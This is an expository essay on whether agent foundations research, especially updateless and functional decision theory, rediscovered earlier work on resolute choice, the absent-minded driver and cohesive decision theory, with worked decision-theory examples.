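# Did Agent Foundations Research Reinvent Existing Academic Results?

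## What agent foundations research is and what it is accused of

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how an ideal agent would reason and choose. An agent here is anything that has some model of its surroundings and picks actions that serve a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. Researchers in the field want to make advanced AI safe. They hope to find a theory general enough to cover machines far more capable than people, so that designers could predict how such a machine would behave before switching it on.

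Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), compares this ambition to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which identified what a step-by-step procedure can compute. Altair, who has worked independently in the field since 2022, starts from optimisation, meaning steering a system into a small subset of its possible states. A good definition should settle whether awkward examples count, such as a ball rolling downhill or a bottle cap that keeps the water in. Altair would also like a proof that anything able to succeed across many different worlds must build a model of the one it is in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put other problems first: how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy it, what probability it should give to a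 mathematical statement it has had no time to check, and whether it could trust a successor cleverer than itself.

Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), describes the plan of agent foundations research as developing a rigorous account of agents, then deriving impossibility results and necessary conditions, and finally designing systems that stay safe when they examine and change themselves.

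Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field's subject as a real phenomenon that researchers study almost entirely by mathematical or philosophical means. Such a field gathers little data of its own and produces definitions, theorems and arguments. Its methods matter for the dispute over its originality because a logician or an economist with no interest in AI may have produced the same results decades ago.

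### Who does it and where it appears

Much of the early work took shape on LessWrong, a web forum that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* records that Vladimir Nesov posed a new decision problem that March, and that in August the computer engineer Wei Dai posted the proposal that became updateless decision theory. MIRI had existed since 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. Its staff wrote technical reports and conference papers, and a great deal of other work appeared as posts on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for specialists. Neither site sends posts to academic referees before they appear. The outputs that Arb Research lists for 2025 are still a mixture of papers and forum posts.

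MIRI (2024) announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting with its agent foundations team. The leadership had considered making the team an independent group sponsored by MIRI but decided against it. By then MIRI was working mainly to make a halt in AI development more likely.

Few people still worked at agent foundations organisations by September 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a count from that month, lists ten people for MIRI's former team and eight for the three groups still active: five at Altair's Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Those eight were a little over one per cent of the 620 people it counts in technical AI safety. The figure is too low for agent foundations as a whole, because the count covers only people at organisations, and former MIRI researchers were by then mostly applying for grants individually.

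In 2026 the field is a network of individuals and very small groups who meet at events. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day conference of about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March, the third in its series. Its organiser, Iliad, expected 150 to 200 people at a broader conference on mathematical alignment research in August. AIXI Labs, a new organisation with a core team of three, bases its work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AFFINE ran its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* near Prague from 28 April to 28 May and has scheduled a second for January.

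The thirty participants of that seminar came to think about the foundations of the problem, and the organisers discouraged them from aiming at quick output. *AFFINE: a retrospective* (2026), the organisers' account, cites as a sign that this worked the whiteboards that participants filled "instead of writing (or reading) papers". Altair describes a related habit of working on problems first and studying a branch of mathematics only after it would have helped a few times. This may well be a good way to have ideas, but someone who works like this will sometimes derive a result that is already in a textbook.

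### The charge, and two others that travel with it

Critics say that much of agent foundations consists of known results from philosophy, logic, computer science, economics and statistics under new names. Gregory Lewis made an early version of this criticism in the discussion under his Effective Altruism Forum essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which argues that people should usually defer to expert opinion. He wrote that when LessWrong writers set out their answer to a philosophical question, the argument "often turns out to be recapitulating extant literature". He named the logical positivists of about a century ago and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, about half a century ago, as precedents for their general outlook.

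Lewis's remark was about LessWrong philosophy in general, including its treatment of God and the mind, which is broader than how people use it. On decision theory, Lewis complained instead that academic specialists who had seen MIRI's work were "at best lukewarm, and at worst scathing". Lewis had heard this in conversations, was not a decision theorist, and regretted being unable to demonstrate the faults directly. A defender replied in the same thread that the component ideas had been scattered across several fields, where specialists were unlikely to combine them. Nobody in the exchange compared a forum result with a published one line by line, so the remark is best taken as a hypothesis to check case by case.

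A later and sharper version of the accusation points to specific academic work. In a LessWrong thread that Dai had started, a philosopher asked why proponents of updateless decision theory did not know of academic analogues from the early 1990s that appeared in an introductory article of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Academic philosophers write the encyclopedia, and students tend to consult it first.

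People who make this charge often conflate it with the complaint that the work is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), for example, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a theory by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares recommends irrational choices. If Schwarz is right, that theory fails whether or not anybody had thought of it before. The two complaints are also slightly in tension, since a faithful copy of a sound theory would be sound.

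Another common complaint is that the work has no bearing on present AI systems, which are neural networks that companies train on large amounts of data. The complaint has some basis. Altair's agenda leaves most questions about such networks out of scope, and it includes no experiments, on the ground that running them now would be a gesture towards scientific virtue and would not advance the research. When MIRI let its team go, an employee explained in the comments that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the employee still considered its existence a net good. That judgement concerned the promise of the research, not the originality of its results, and other researchers judge the promise of theory differently. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that staff from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the startup Timaeus have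 founded a nonprofit called Sequent, partly because they doubt that the AI companies' experimental programmes can give confidence in a system before anyone trains it.

### What counts as reinvention

Reinvention means producing an idea or result that an accessible earlier work already contained, without knowing or citing that work. A researcher who cites a predecessor and adds a small step has reinvented nothing. Nor does the word fit when the only predecessor lay unpublished in somebody's drawer. Four tests help to apply the definition and to judge how much a given case matters:

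- Is the result the same? A new vocabulary does not make a new theorem, and a shared theme does not make two theorems one.
- Was the earlier work available, and when did the later researchers cite it? A citation in the first version, one that a referee asked for and one that never came are quite different histories.
- What does the later work add? It may be a proof, a wider scope, a combination of parts or a use that nobody had considered.
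- Did missing the earlier work cost anything? The price might be years of effort, an error that others had already corrected, or readers who stopped taking the authors seriously.

A well-known case from medicine illustrates the tests. In 1994 Mary Tai, a nutrition researcher, published a paper in the journal *Diabetes Care* on measuring the area under a glucose curve. Doctors give a patient a sugary drink, measure the glucose in the blood at intervals, and use the area under the resulting curve to summarize the body's response. Tai's method, which she called Tai's Model, divided the area into strips, treated each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top, and added up the areas.

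Suppose a reading is 90 at the start and 150 after 30 minutes. The rectangle has an area of 30 × 90 = 2,700 and the triangle has an area of ½ × 30 × 60 = 900, for a total of 3,600. The trapezoidal rule, which students meet in a first calculus course, multiplies the width by the average of the two heights, which gives 30 × (90 + 150) / 2 = 3,600. The two methods always agree, because for a strip of width *w* with heights *a* and *b*, the rectangle and triangle add up to *wa* + ½*w*(*b* − *a*), which simplifies to the trapezoidal rule's formula, *w*(*a* + *b*)/2.

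Tai's result is exactly the trapezoidal rule, which is in any calculus textbook. Tai did not cite the earlier work, and readers pointed out the match in letters to the journal later that year. Tai answered that she had worked the method out independently. There is no need to doubt this, since people who reinvent a result usually do find it independently. The paper did add a comparison with other formulas that medical researchers were using, and Tai found that some of them missed the true area by a wide margin. The reinvention did little harm, since the method gives good answers. But a reader who knows it only as Tai's Model has no reason to look up what mathematicians have proved about the trapezoidal rule, such as how large its error can be and which methods do better with the same number of readings.

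### Some logic, probability and decision theory

The disputed work draws on a few ideas that are standard in the fields they come from. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One such rule derives "the road is wet" from "if it has rained, the road is wet" and "it has rained". A computer can therefore check a proof without understanding what it is about. The axioms and rules together make up a theory, and a theory is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction. MIRI researchers used these ideas to model agents that act only once they have proved that an action is acceptable.

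Two uncertain facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose two colleagues live in different parts of a city where it snows on half of all days. Each has an 80% chance of being late on a snowy day and a 20% chance on a clear one, and only the snow connects their journeys. Someone who doesn't know whether it snowed would give each of them a 50% chance of being late. If the first arrives late, the second's chance rises to 68%, because the first's lateness is evidence of snow. Someone who already knows it snowed would put the second's chance at 80% whether or not the first is late. Statisticians use such patterns to infer what causes what.

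The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines decision theory as the study of the reasoning that underlies an agent's choices. The field's usual rule is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a farmer can harvest today for a certain 60 units of utility, or wait a week for a crop worth 100 if the weather stays dry and 10 if it rains. With a 70 per cent chance of dry weather, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so the farmer should wait. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected utility of waiting drops to 55, so the farmer should harvest today.

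The farmer's choice has no effect on the weather and is no evidence about it either. Trouble starts when a choice is evidence about something it doesn't affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

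Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and with these prizes would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

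Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. Nothing you do now can change the contents of the box. If *p* is your probability that the million is already inside, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends taking both.

Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before choosing. He holds that taking both is plainly rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that nearly everyone who takes only one box gets $1 million, while most people who take both get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the same payoffs that a way of choosing is rational if it leaves the agent better off, and they conclude that the standard theories get these cases wrong.

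## Updateless decision theory and the older idea of keeping to a plan

If we judge a way of choosing by how well off it leaves the agent, it matters when we judge it. A choice can look best *ex ante*, before the relevant information arrives, and foolish afterwards. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described on LessWrong in August 2009, an agent evaluates its options from the earlier standpoint. It picks the policy, or rule assigning an action to everything it might observe, that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything. It then takes the action that policy prescribes for its actual situation, even if that action now looks like a clear loss.

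For decades before 2009, philosophers and economists had been writing about agents who stick to a plan. Some of that work is only loosely related to UDT, but some comes very close to it.

### A bet you have already lost

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, which appeared five months before Dai's. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin came up tails. Omega now tells you all this for the first time and asks for the $100.

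Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov ruled out easy solutions by stipulating that you had never heard of the game, so you could not have signed a contract in advance, and that you will not meet Omega again.

Omega's predictions do not have to be perfect. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. The policy costs $50 on average, and a one-point increase is worth the same amount (0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01).

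LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay when Omega asks, although both would have favored agreeing beforehand. CDT recommends refusing because paying causes only a loss. EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it recommends refusing here because, once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is no longer evidence that you will receive anything.

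In ordinary problems it makes no difference whether you plan ahead or decide as you go. Suppose the farmer from the earlier example will hear a weather forecast before choosing. A policy *f* then has the value

*V*(*f*) = Σ P(*x*) · *v*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *x* runs over the possible forecasts and *v* is the expected utility of the chosen act given that forecast. Each part of the policy affects only its own term of the sum, so the farmer can wait for the forecast, pick the best act, and end up with the best policy anyway. In Nesov's problem the term for heads depends on what you would do on tails. The sum no longer splits into separate choices, and someone who makes each choice separately gets a worse total.

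A policy's value also depends on what else might have happened. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you had a probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, paying would be worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing would be worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. An updateless agent must therefore use its original probabilities, including those for encounters it now knows did not happen.

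Nesov may not have been the first to think of the puzzle. Another comment under the post attributes a version of it to Joshua Von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

### The agent as a program

Dai describes the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and a few original ones. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Dai then asks what follows if *S* returns *Y* on that input rather than another output.

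When *S* returns *Y* for input *X*, every program that runs *S* on *X* receives *Y*. The choice also affects programs that do not contain *S* but contain something that always gives the same output as *S*. If Omega predicts you by running a faithful copy of your reasoning, your decision also determines what the copy does, though no signal passes between you. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains *S*.

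The agent has a list of programs that might describe its world, with preferences about how each should run. For each output it could give, it estimates how all those programs would run as a result, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It keeps a program on the list even when an observation rules that program out. It may ignore a program its output cannot influence, but only to save work. In the counterfactual mugging, the world where the coin landed heads stays on the list, and the agent's answer on tails still affects what happens there.

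The agent still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored on its accuracy. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. Ordinary updating gives the same answers, but the agent reaches them by asking which output would score best for each history of draws.

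Dai's post offers no method for two large parts of the theory. The agent needs a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess the consequences of its outputs, since it cannot run the whole universe to find out. It also needs somebody to translate preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

The 2009 version also chose one output at a time, for the input it actually received. In February 2010, Dai changed it to choose a policy, which assigns an output to each possible input. Suppose one copy of a program is shown 1 and another is shown 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. Neither answer is better when each copy's choice is considered separately, but the policy "A on 1, B on 2" always wins.

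McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the corrected version. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

where *E* is a possible history of the world, U(*E*) is its utility, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest value. On receiving input *X* it returns *f*\*(*X*). The expensive part of the calculation does not depend on *X* at all, so an agent with enough computing power could do it once and never think again.

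### Strategies and resolute choice

A game theorist would recognise *f*\* as a strategy, which in game theory means a complete plan. A strategy for White in chess, for example, specifies a reply to every position that might come up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the subject, reduced games of many moves to a single choice of strategy before play. So both the object that UDT optimises and the practice of ranking such objects by expected utility are as old as game theory. That practice does not explain why a player should keep to the strategy after reaching a position where another move would do better.

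The philosopher Edward McClennen took up that question in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The answer is often introduced with the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses would like to hear the song and sail on, but expects that once he hears it he will want to steer for the rocks. A naive chooser sets off regardless and drowns. A sophisticated chooser foresees the change of heart and takes precautions, such as having himself tied to the mast or taking a longer route. McClennen defended resolute choice, on which a rational agent can adopt the plan of listening and sailing on, and then carry it out without the trouble of such precautions, even though a fresh evaluation at the time would favour departing from it.

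Resolute choice and UDT both allow an earlier evaluation to govern a later act. Resolute choice requires your preferences over plans to match those you would have if you chose once and for all at the start, and it requires you to stay with the plan you prefer. Unlike UDT, it does not specify how to rank the plans. Suppose a very cautious person ranks them by their worst outcome. In Nesov's problem, the worst outcome of paying is a loss of $100 and the worst outcome of refusing is no loss, so this person plans to refuse, refuses when the time comes, and is perfectly resolute. UDT would require the same person to pay, because it ranks policies by expected utility using the agent's original probabilities.

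Resolute choice also starts from a plan that the agent has actually adopted. The agent in Nesov's problem has no such plan, because Omega reveals the game only after the coin toss. A defender of McClennen could try to extend the view to plans the agent would have adopted if it had thought of them, but this is a considerable extension, and UDT already includes it.

### A driver who cannot remember

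Economists found a related conflict in a problem that involves no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied agents who forget what they knew or did. Their best-known example is a driver planning the way home late at night on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both means a night in a motel (1). The exits look identical, and the driver knows that on reaching one, they won't remember whether they have already passed another.

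The driver cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because at the wheel they are indistinguishable. The best that planning can do is to fix a probability *p* of continuing at any exit. The driver then gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always exiting is worth 0.

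The problem arises when a driver who planned always to continue reaches an exit and reconsiders. The driver gives a probability of one half to this being the first exit, so leaving the motorway has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 from always continuing. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* quotes Piccione and Rubinstein's remark that this driver wants to change the plan despite having no new information and no new preferences.

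Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the best plan, *p* = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. When he sees an exit, it therefore seems reasonable for him to put the chance that it is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he then chooses a new *p* for the rest of the journey, he will maximise 0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*). The best value is *p* = 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3.

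Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. A driver at one exit controls only the choice made there and should take behaviour at the other exit as given. If the driver would continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, then continuing now is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting now is also worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

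UDT reaches 2/3 more directly. The same program receives the same input at both exits, so its output determines both choices, and it should choose the output with the best total effect. Game theorists had long used a version of this idea, requiring a strategy to prescribe the same thing at positions that a player cannot tell apart. They did not apply the requirement to a predictor's model of the player, or to another program that happens to compute the same function. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they aimed to point out faults in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. They did not set out to propose a new rule for choosing.

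Dai found this literature within about five weeks of the first account of UDT. The post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, from 16 September 2009, credits the problem to Piccione and Rubinstein and works from the paper by Aumann and colleagues.

### Cohesive decision theory

The closest match is *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), by the philosopher Christopher Meacham. It responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster. In one, Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Accepting each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9.

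Eve would have been safe if she could have bound herself to stop after, say, the hundredth piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself, not in the theory. Meacham rejected this excuse because it amounts to telling Eve that she would be fine in a different situation. The excuse would be good if every rule led her to disaster, but Meacham could write down one that does not.

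The rule is that an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy, *CS*, as a function that picks an available act for every decision problem the agent might face. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) · *iu*(*w*),

where *w* runs over possible worlds, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is the initial credence, or degree of belief, that the agent gives to *w* on the supposition that it follows *CS*. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that it picks out. Applied to Nesov's coin, with Omega's prediction tied to the strategy, the sum is $4,950 for the strategy of paying and nothing for the strategy of refusing.

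Meacham's formula for cohesive decision theory is nearly the same as McAllister's formula for UDT. Both rank complete mappings from situations to acts by expected utility, using the probabilities that the agent held at the start. Meacham also stresses that cohesive decision theory, unlike McClennen's view, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The theory can therefore advise someone whom Omega has taken by surprise. It also takes account of learning, as Dai's urn example does, because a strategy may prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge.

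Both proposals also leave their starting point partly unsettled. Meacham's makes every decision depend on initial credences, so he has to specify which credences those are. He finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person happened to have, and prefers those the person ought to have with no evidence. Dai's agent needs an equally delicate choice of which possible worlds to care about and how much.

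Meacham's theory and UDT differ in how their formulas treat the supposition that you follow a strategy. Meacham leaves this open. Using ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of his theory, and using the probability of what the strategy would cause gives a causal one. If Omega made its prediction before you were born, your strategy cannot cause that prediction, so the causal version holds it fixed and recommends keeping your $100. The evidential version recommends paying, because following the strategy is evidence of a favourable prediction. UDT also recommends paying, because Omega's prediction and your choice are outputs of the same computation. UDT and the evidential version therefore tend to recommend the same actions, but for different reasons.

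The published paper comes even closer to Dai in a footnote, where Meacham sketches a "global" version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and selects the best assignment overall. This is meant to allow coordination between agents as well as between one agent's acts at different times. Dai's copies coordinate for the narrower reason that they run the same program.

Cohesive decision theory reached print in 2010, after UDT, but a draft dated 20 May 2009 (Meacham 2009) already contains the rule and the formula under the name "committal decision theory". Dai's UDT post followed twelve weeks later. Neither cites the other, and Meacham and Dai most likely arrived at the same rule independently within a few months.

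### Dai and the philosophers compare notes

Dai was slow to notice the match. In early 2024 Dai remarked on LessWrong that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered UDT, and asked how large their blind spots were. Sylvester Kollin answered that UDT had no rigorous statement or published paper behind it, and that it was unclear how it differed from resolute choice and cohesive decision theory. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had similarly doubted on a podcast whether the forum's theories were yet precise enough to count as rivals to the standard ones. In the LessWrong thread, the philosopher Sami Petersen asked about the Stanford Encyclopedia article.

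Dai thought Petersen's question was unfair. Meacham's paper came out after UDT, and Dai, who had stopped working actively on decision theory, had probably seen it at some point and forgotten it. Dai granted that cohesive decision theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on how one fills Meacham's slot. But UDT as Dai first described it also treats the agent as a computation, and Dai knew of no academic work that combined this with updatelessness before MIRI researchers published on functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT.

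The defence is good for Meacham but does not cover McClennen, whose book was nineteen years old when Dai posted. The argument about the combination is harder to judge. Kollin suggested that one could get something very like UDT by putting the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's version of causal decision theory into Meacham's formula, and asked why that combination should interest philosophers more than any other. On paper it is a small step, since the formula already has a place for such a theory. The hard part is saying what would logically follow if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give. UDT leaves this to the mathematical intuition subroutine, which is the most original part of the proposal but also the least finished, because nobody has specified it.

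By 2024 Dai regarded UDT as more a promising direction than a satisfactory theory, having found no rigorous formulation without serious problems. Dai was unsure whether a person should pay Omega, but was more confident that designers should build AI systems that pay.

### Why keep to a plan that has stopped paying?

Kollin's impression was that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or even incoherent, at least as a rule based on preference. Their main objection is that you made the plan for its results. If departing from it would now give better results by your own standards, having once preferred it does not seem to be a reason to continue. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice seems compelling to someone assessing a whole sequence of choices from outside, but that the person who has to act is not in that position.

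Part of the reply is that decisions would be pointless if they made no difference to what we did later. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that a past decision does not physically force anyone to act, but it appears to have rational authority over later conduct, and a person who acts on it remains in rational control. McClennen's supporters can add that agents who respect this authority do better by their own standards, as the resolute Ulysses does. These replies help someone tempted to abandon an earlier decision, but they do little for someone who meets Omega without warning.

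Several people had asked why an agent should do what seems reasonable on its initial credences when it now has better ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current credences, the question assumes that standard decision theory is right. If the question is why anyone should believe the cohesive theory, Meacham answers that its recommendations match our intuitions at least as well as the standard theory's do. This meets the charge of incoherence, but support for the theory then depends on intuitions about particular cases, and not all of those favour it. The evidential version takes only one box even when both are transparent and the million is visible, which Meacham lists among the theory's counterintuitive results. Many people will also find paying Omega counterintuitive.

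Some forum writers have lately moved closer to McClennen's language. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes to keep the forum's recommendations while grounding them in something like cooperation with your past self. It treats this as a consideration from outside decision theory, and claims that the recommendations then seem much less absurd. This concedes something to the objection, since it no longer insists that paying is simply the best choice for the person at the moment of payment. It also returns the forum to the question Bermúdez and Ferrero were discussing in 2010, which is what claim an earlier self has on a later one. Others have not changed their position. An August 2025 LessWrong post is titled *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*.

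### How UDT fares on the four tests

Updateless decision theory matches some of its predecessors more closely than others. Resolute choice contains the general idea that a judgement made in advance can bind a later act, but not the rule of maximising expected utility on one's original probabilities. The analysis of the absent-minded driver contains that rule for one kind of forgetful agent. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory contains the rule in full generality, and the match is close enough that Dai accepted it. None of the three treats the agent as a computation that may run in several places.

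McClennen's book and the papers on the driver were easy to obtain in 2009, but Dai's August post mentions neither. Dai cited the driver papers the following month. Meacham's rule was still in an unpublished draft that summer, so nobody can reasonably be blamed for missing it. "Reinvention" therefore fits the general idea of keeping to a plan, but "simultaneous discovery" is more accurate for the specific rule.

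UDT added the computational view, which gives a uniform way to handle predictors, copies and forgetful agents. Philosophers and economists had mostly treated these in separate literatures. This is a real contribution, even though no one has yet stated the view precisely.

Missing the earlier work seems to have done only modest harm. Nobody has shown that it led Dai into an error that McClennen or Meacham had already corrected. But people on the forum did repeat earlier discussions. One commenter under Nesov's post asked why anybody would use an old prior in place of current beliefs, an objection that Meacham had already collected from colleagues and tried to answer. It also lost the forum some goodwill, since a question about academia's blind spots invited the obvious retort. Philosophers have done little with cohesive decision theory. Kollin thought this might be because Meacham used it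 mainly as a counterexample and mentioned its independent interest only in a footnote.

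## Functional decision theory and the predecessors its referee named

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the version of these ideas that MIRI researchers submitted to philosophy journals. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) call it a generalisation of UDT and a successor to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal. One journal rejected the main paper on FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed that paper, then posted much of his report online, including a complaint that the paper didn't mention two earlier theories that FDT closely resembles.

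### Two prisoners who think alike

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose the output that would have the best results, including its effects through anything else that depends on the same function.

Schwarz illustrates the theory with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

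Under CDT, Twinky treats the clone's choice as fixed. Confessing then shortens her sentence whatever the clone does, from one year to none if the clone stays silent and from ten years to five if the clone confesses. She therefore confesses, the clone reasons the same way, and each serves five years.

Under FDT, Twinky first asks what else depends on the function she is computing. The clone's choice does, because the clone computes the same function. She then supposes that the function outputs "silent", in which case both stay silent and she serves one year. If she supposes instead that it outputs "confess", both confess and she serves five. One year is better, so she stays silent.

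The copy need not be perfect. If the clone matches Twinky's choice with probability *p*, she serves an average of *p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 9*p* years if she stays silent and 5*p* years if she confesses, so silence is better when *p* is above about 71 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares write both rules with an operator called "do", which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value and changes only what depends on that variable, according to a graph that the agent has of its world. CDT picks the act *a* with the highest

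E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where *V* is utility and *x* is what the agent has observed. FDT picks the act with the highest

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)),

where *P* stands for the agent's beliefs and *G* for its graph. So a CDT agent imagines changing its physical act, and an FDT agent imagines changing the output of its function.

FDT also uses the observation *x* differently. A CDT agent takes what it sees as given, while an FDT agent uses it only to work out which output it is choosing, namely the output for someone who sees *x*. This matters in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An FDT agent that sees the million still compares the two possible outputs for "I see a full box". If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth about $990,000 and taking both about $11,000, so the agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind.

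EDT also recommends silence to Twinky, since her silence would be evidence that her clone stays silent too. EDT and FDT disagree about a letter from a blackmailer. You have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest and accurate predictor writes that it sent this letter only because exactly one of two things is true: either you have no termites and will pay it $1,000, or you have termites and will not pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that you have no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision function affects when such letters arrive but has no effect on termites.

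### Supposing that mathematics were different

If Twinky's function outputs "silent", it does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. To evaluate confessing, she has to suppose that the function outputs "confess", which is mathematically false. FDT needs a rule for working out what else would be true if the function did output "confess", but it doesn't have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its function. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They regard the difficulty as technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

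Schwarz is less hopeful. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept anything that follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, Twinky could conclude both that confessing would make the clone confess and that it would make the clone stay silent. He also asks whether she should hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

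The referee wonders why the agent doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who stays silent here". Agents of that kind could exist, so the supposition isn't impossible. But this change would bring FDT much closer to theories about dispositions, some of which philosophers already had.

### What the referee objected to

Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. He lists four standards for publication in philosophy: a significant point, clear writing, a correct position in the existing literature and coherent arguments for the main claims. He thought the paper met only the first.

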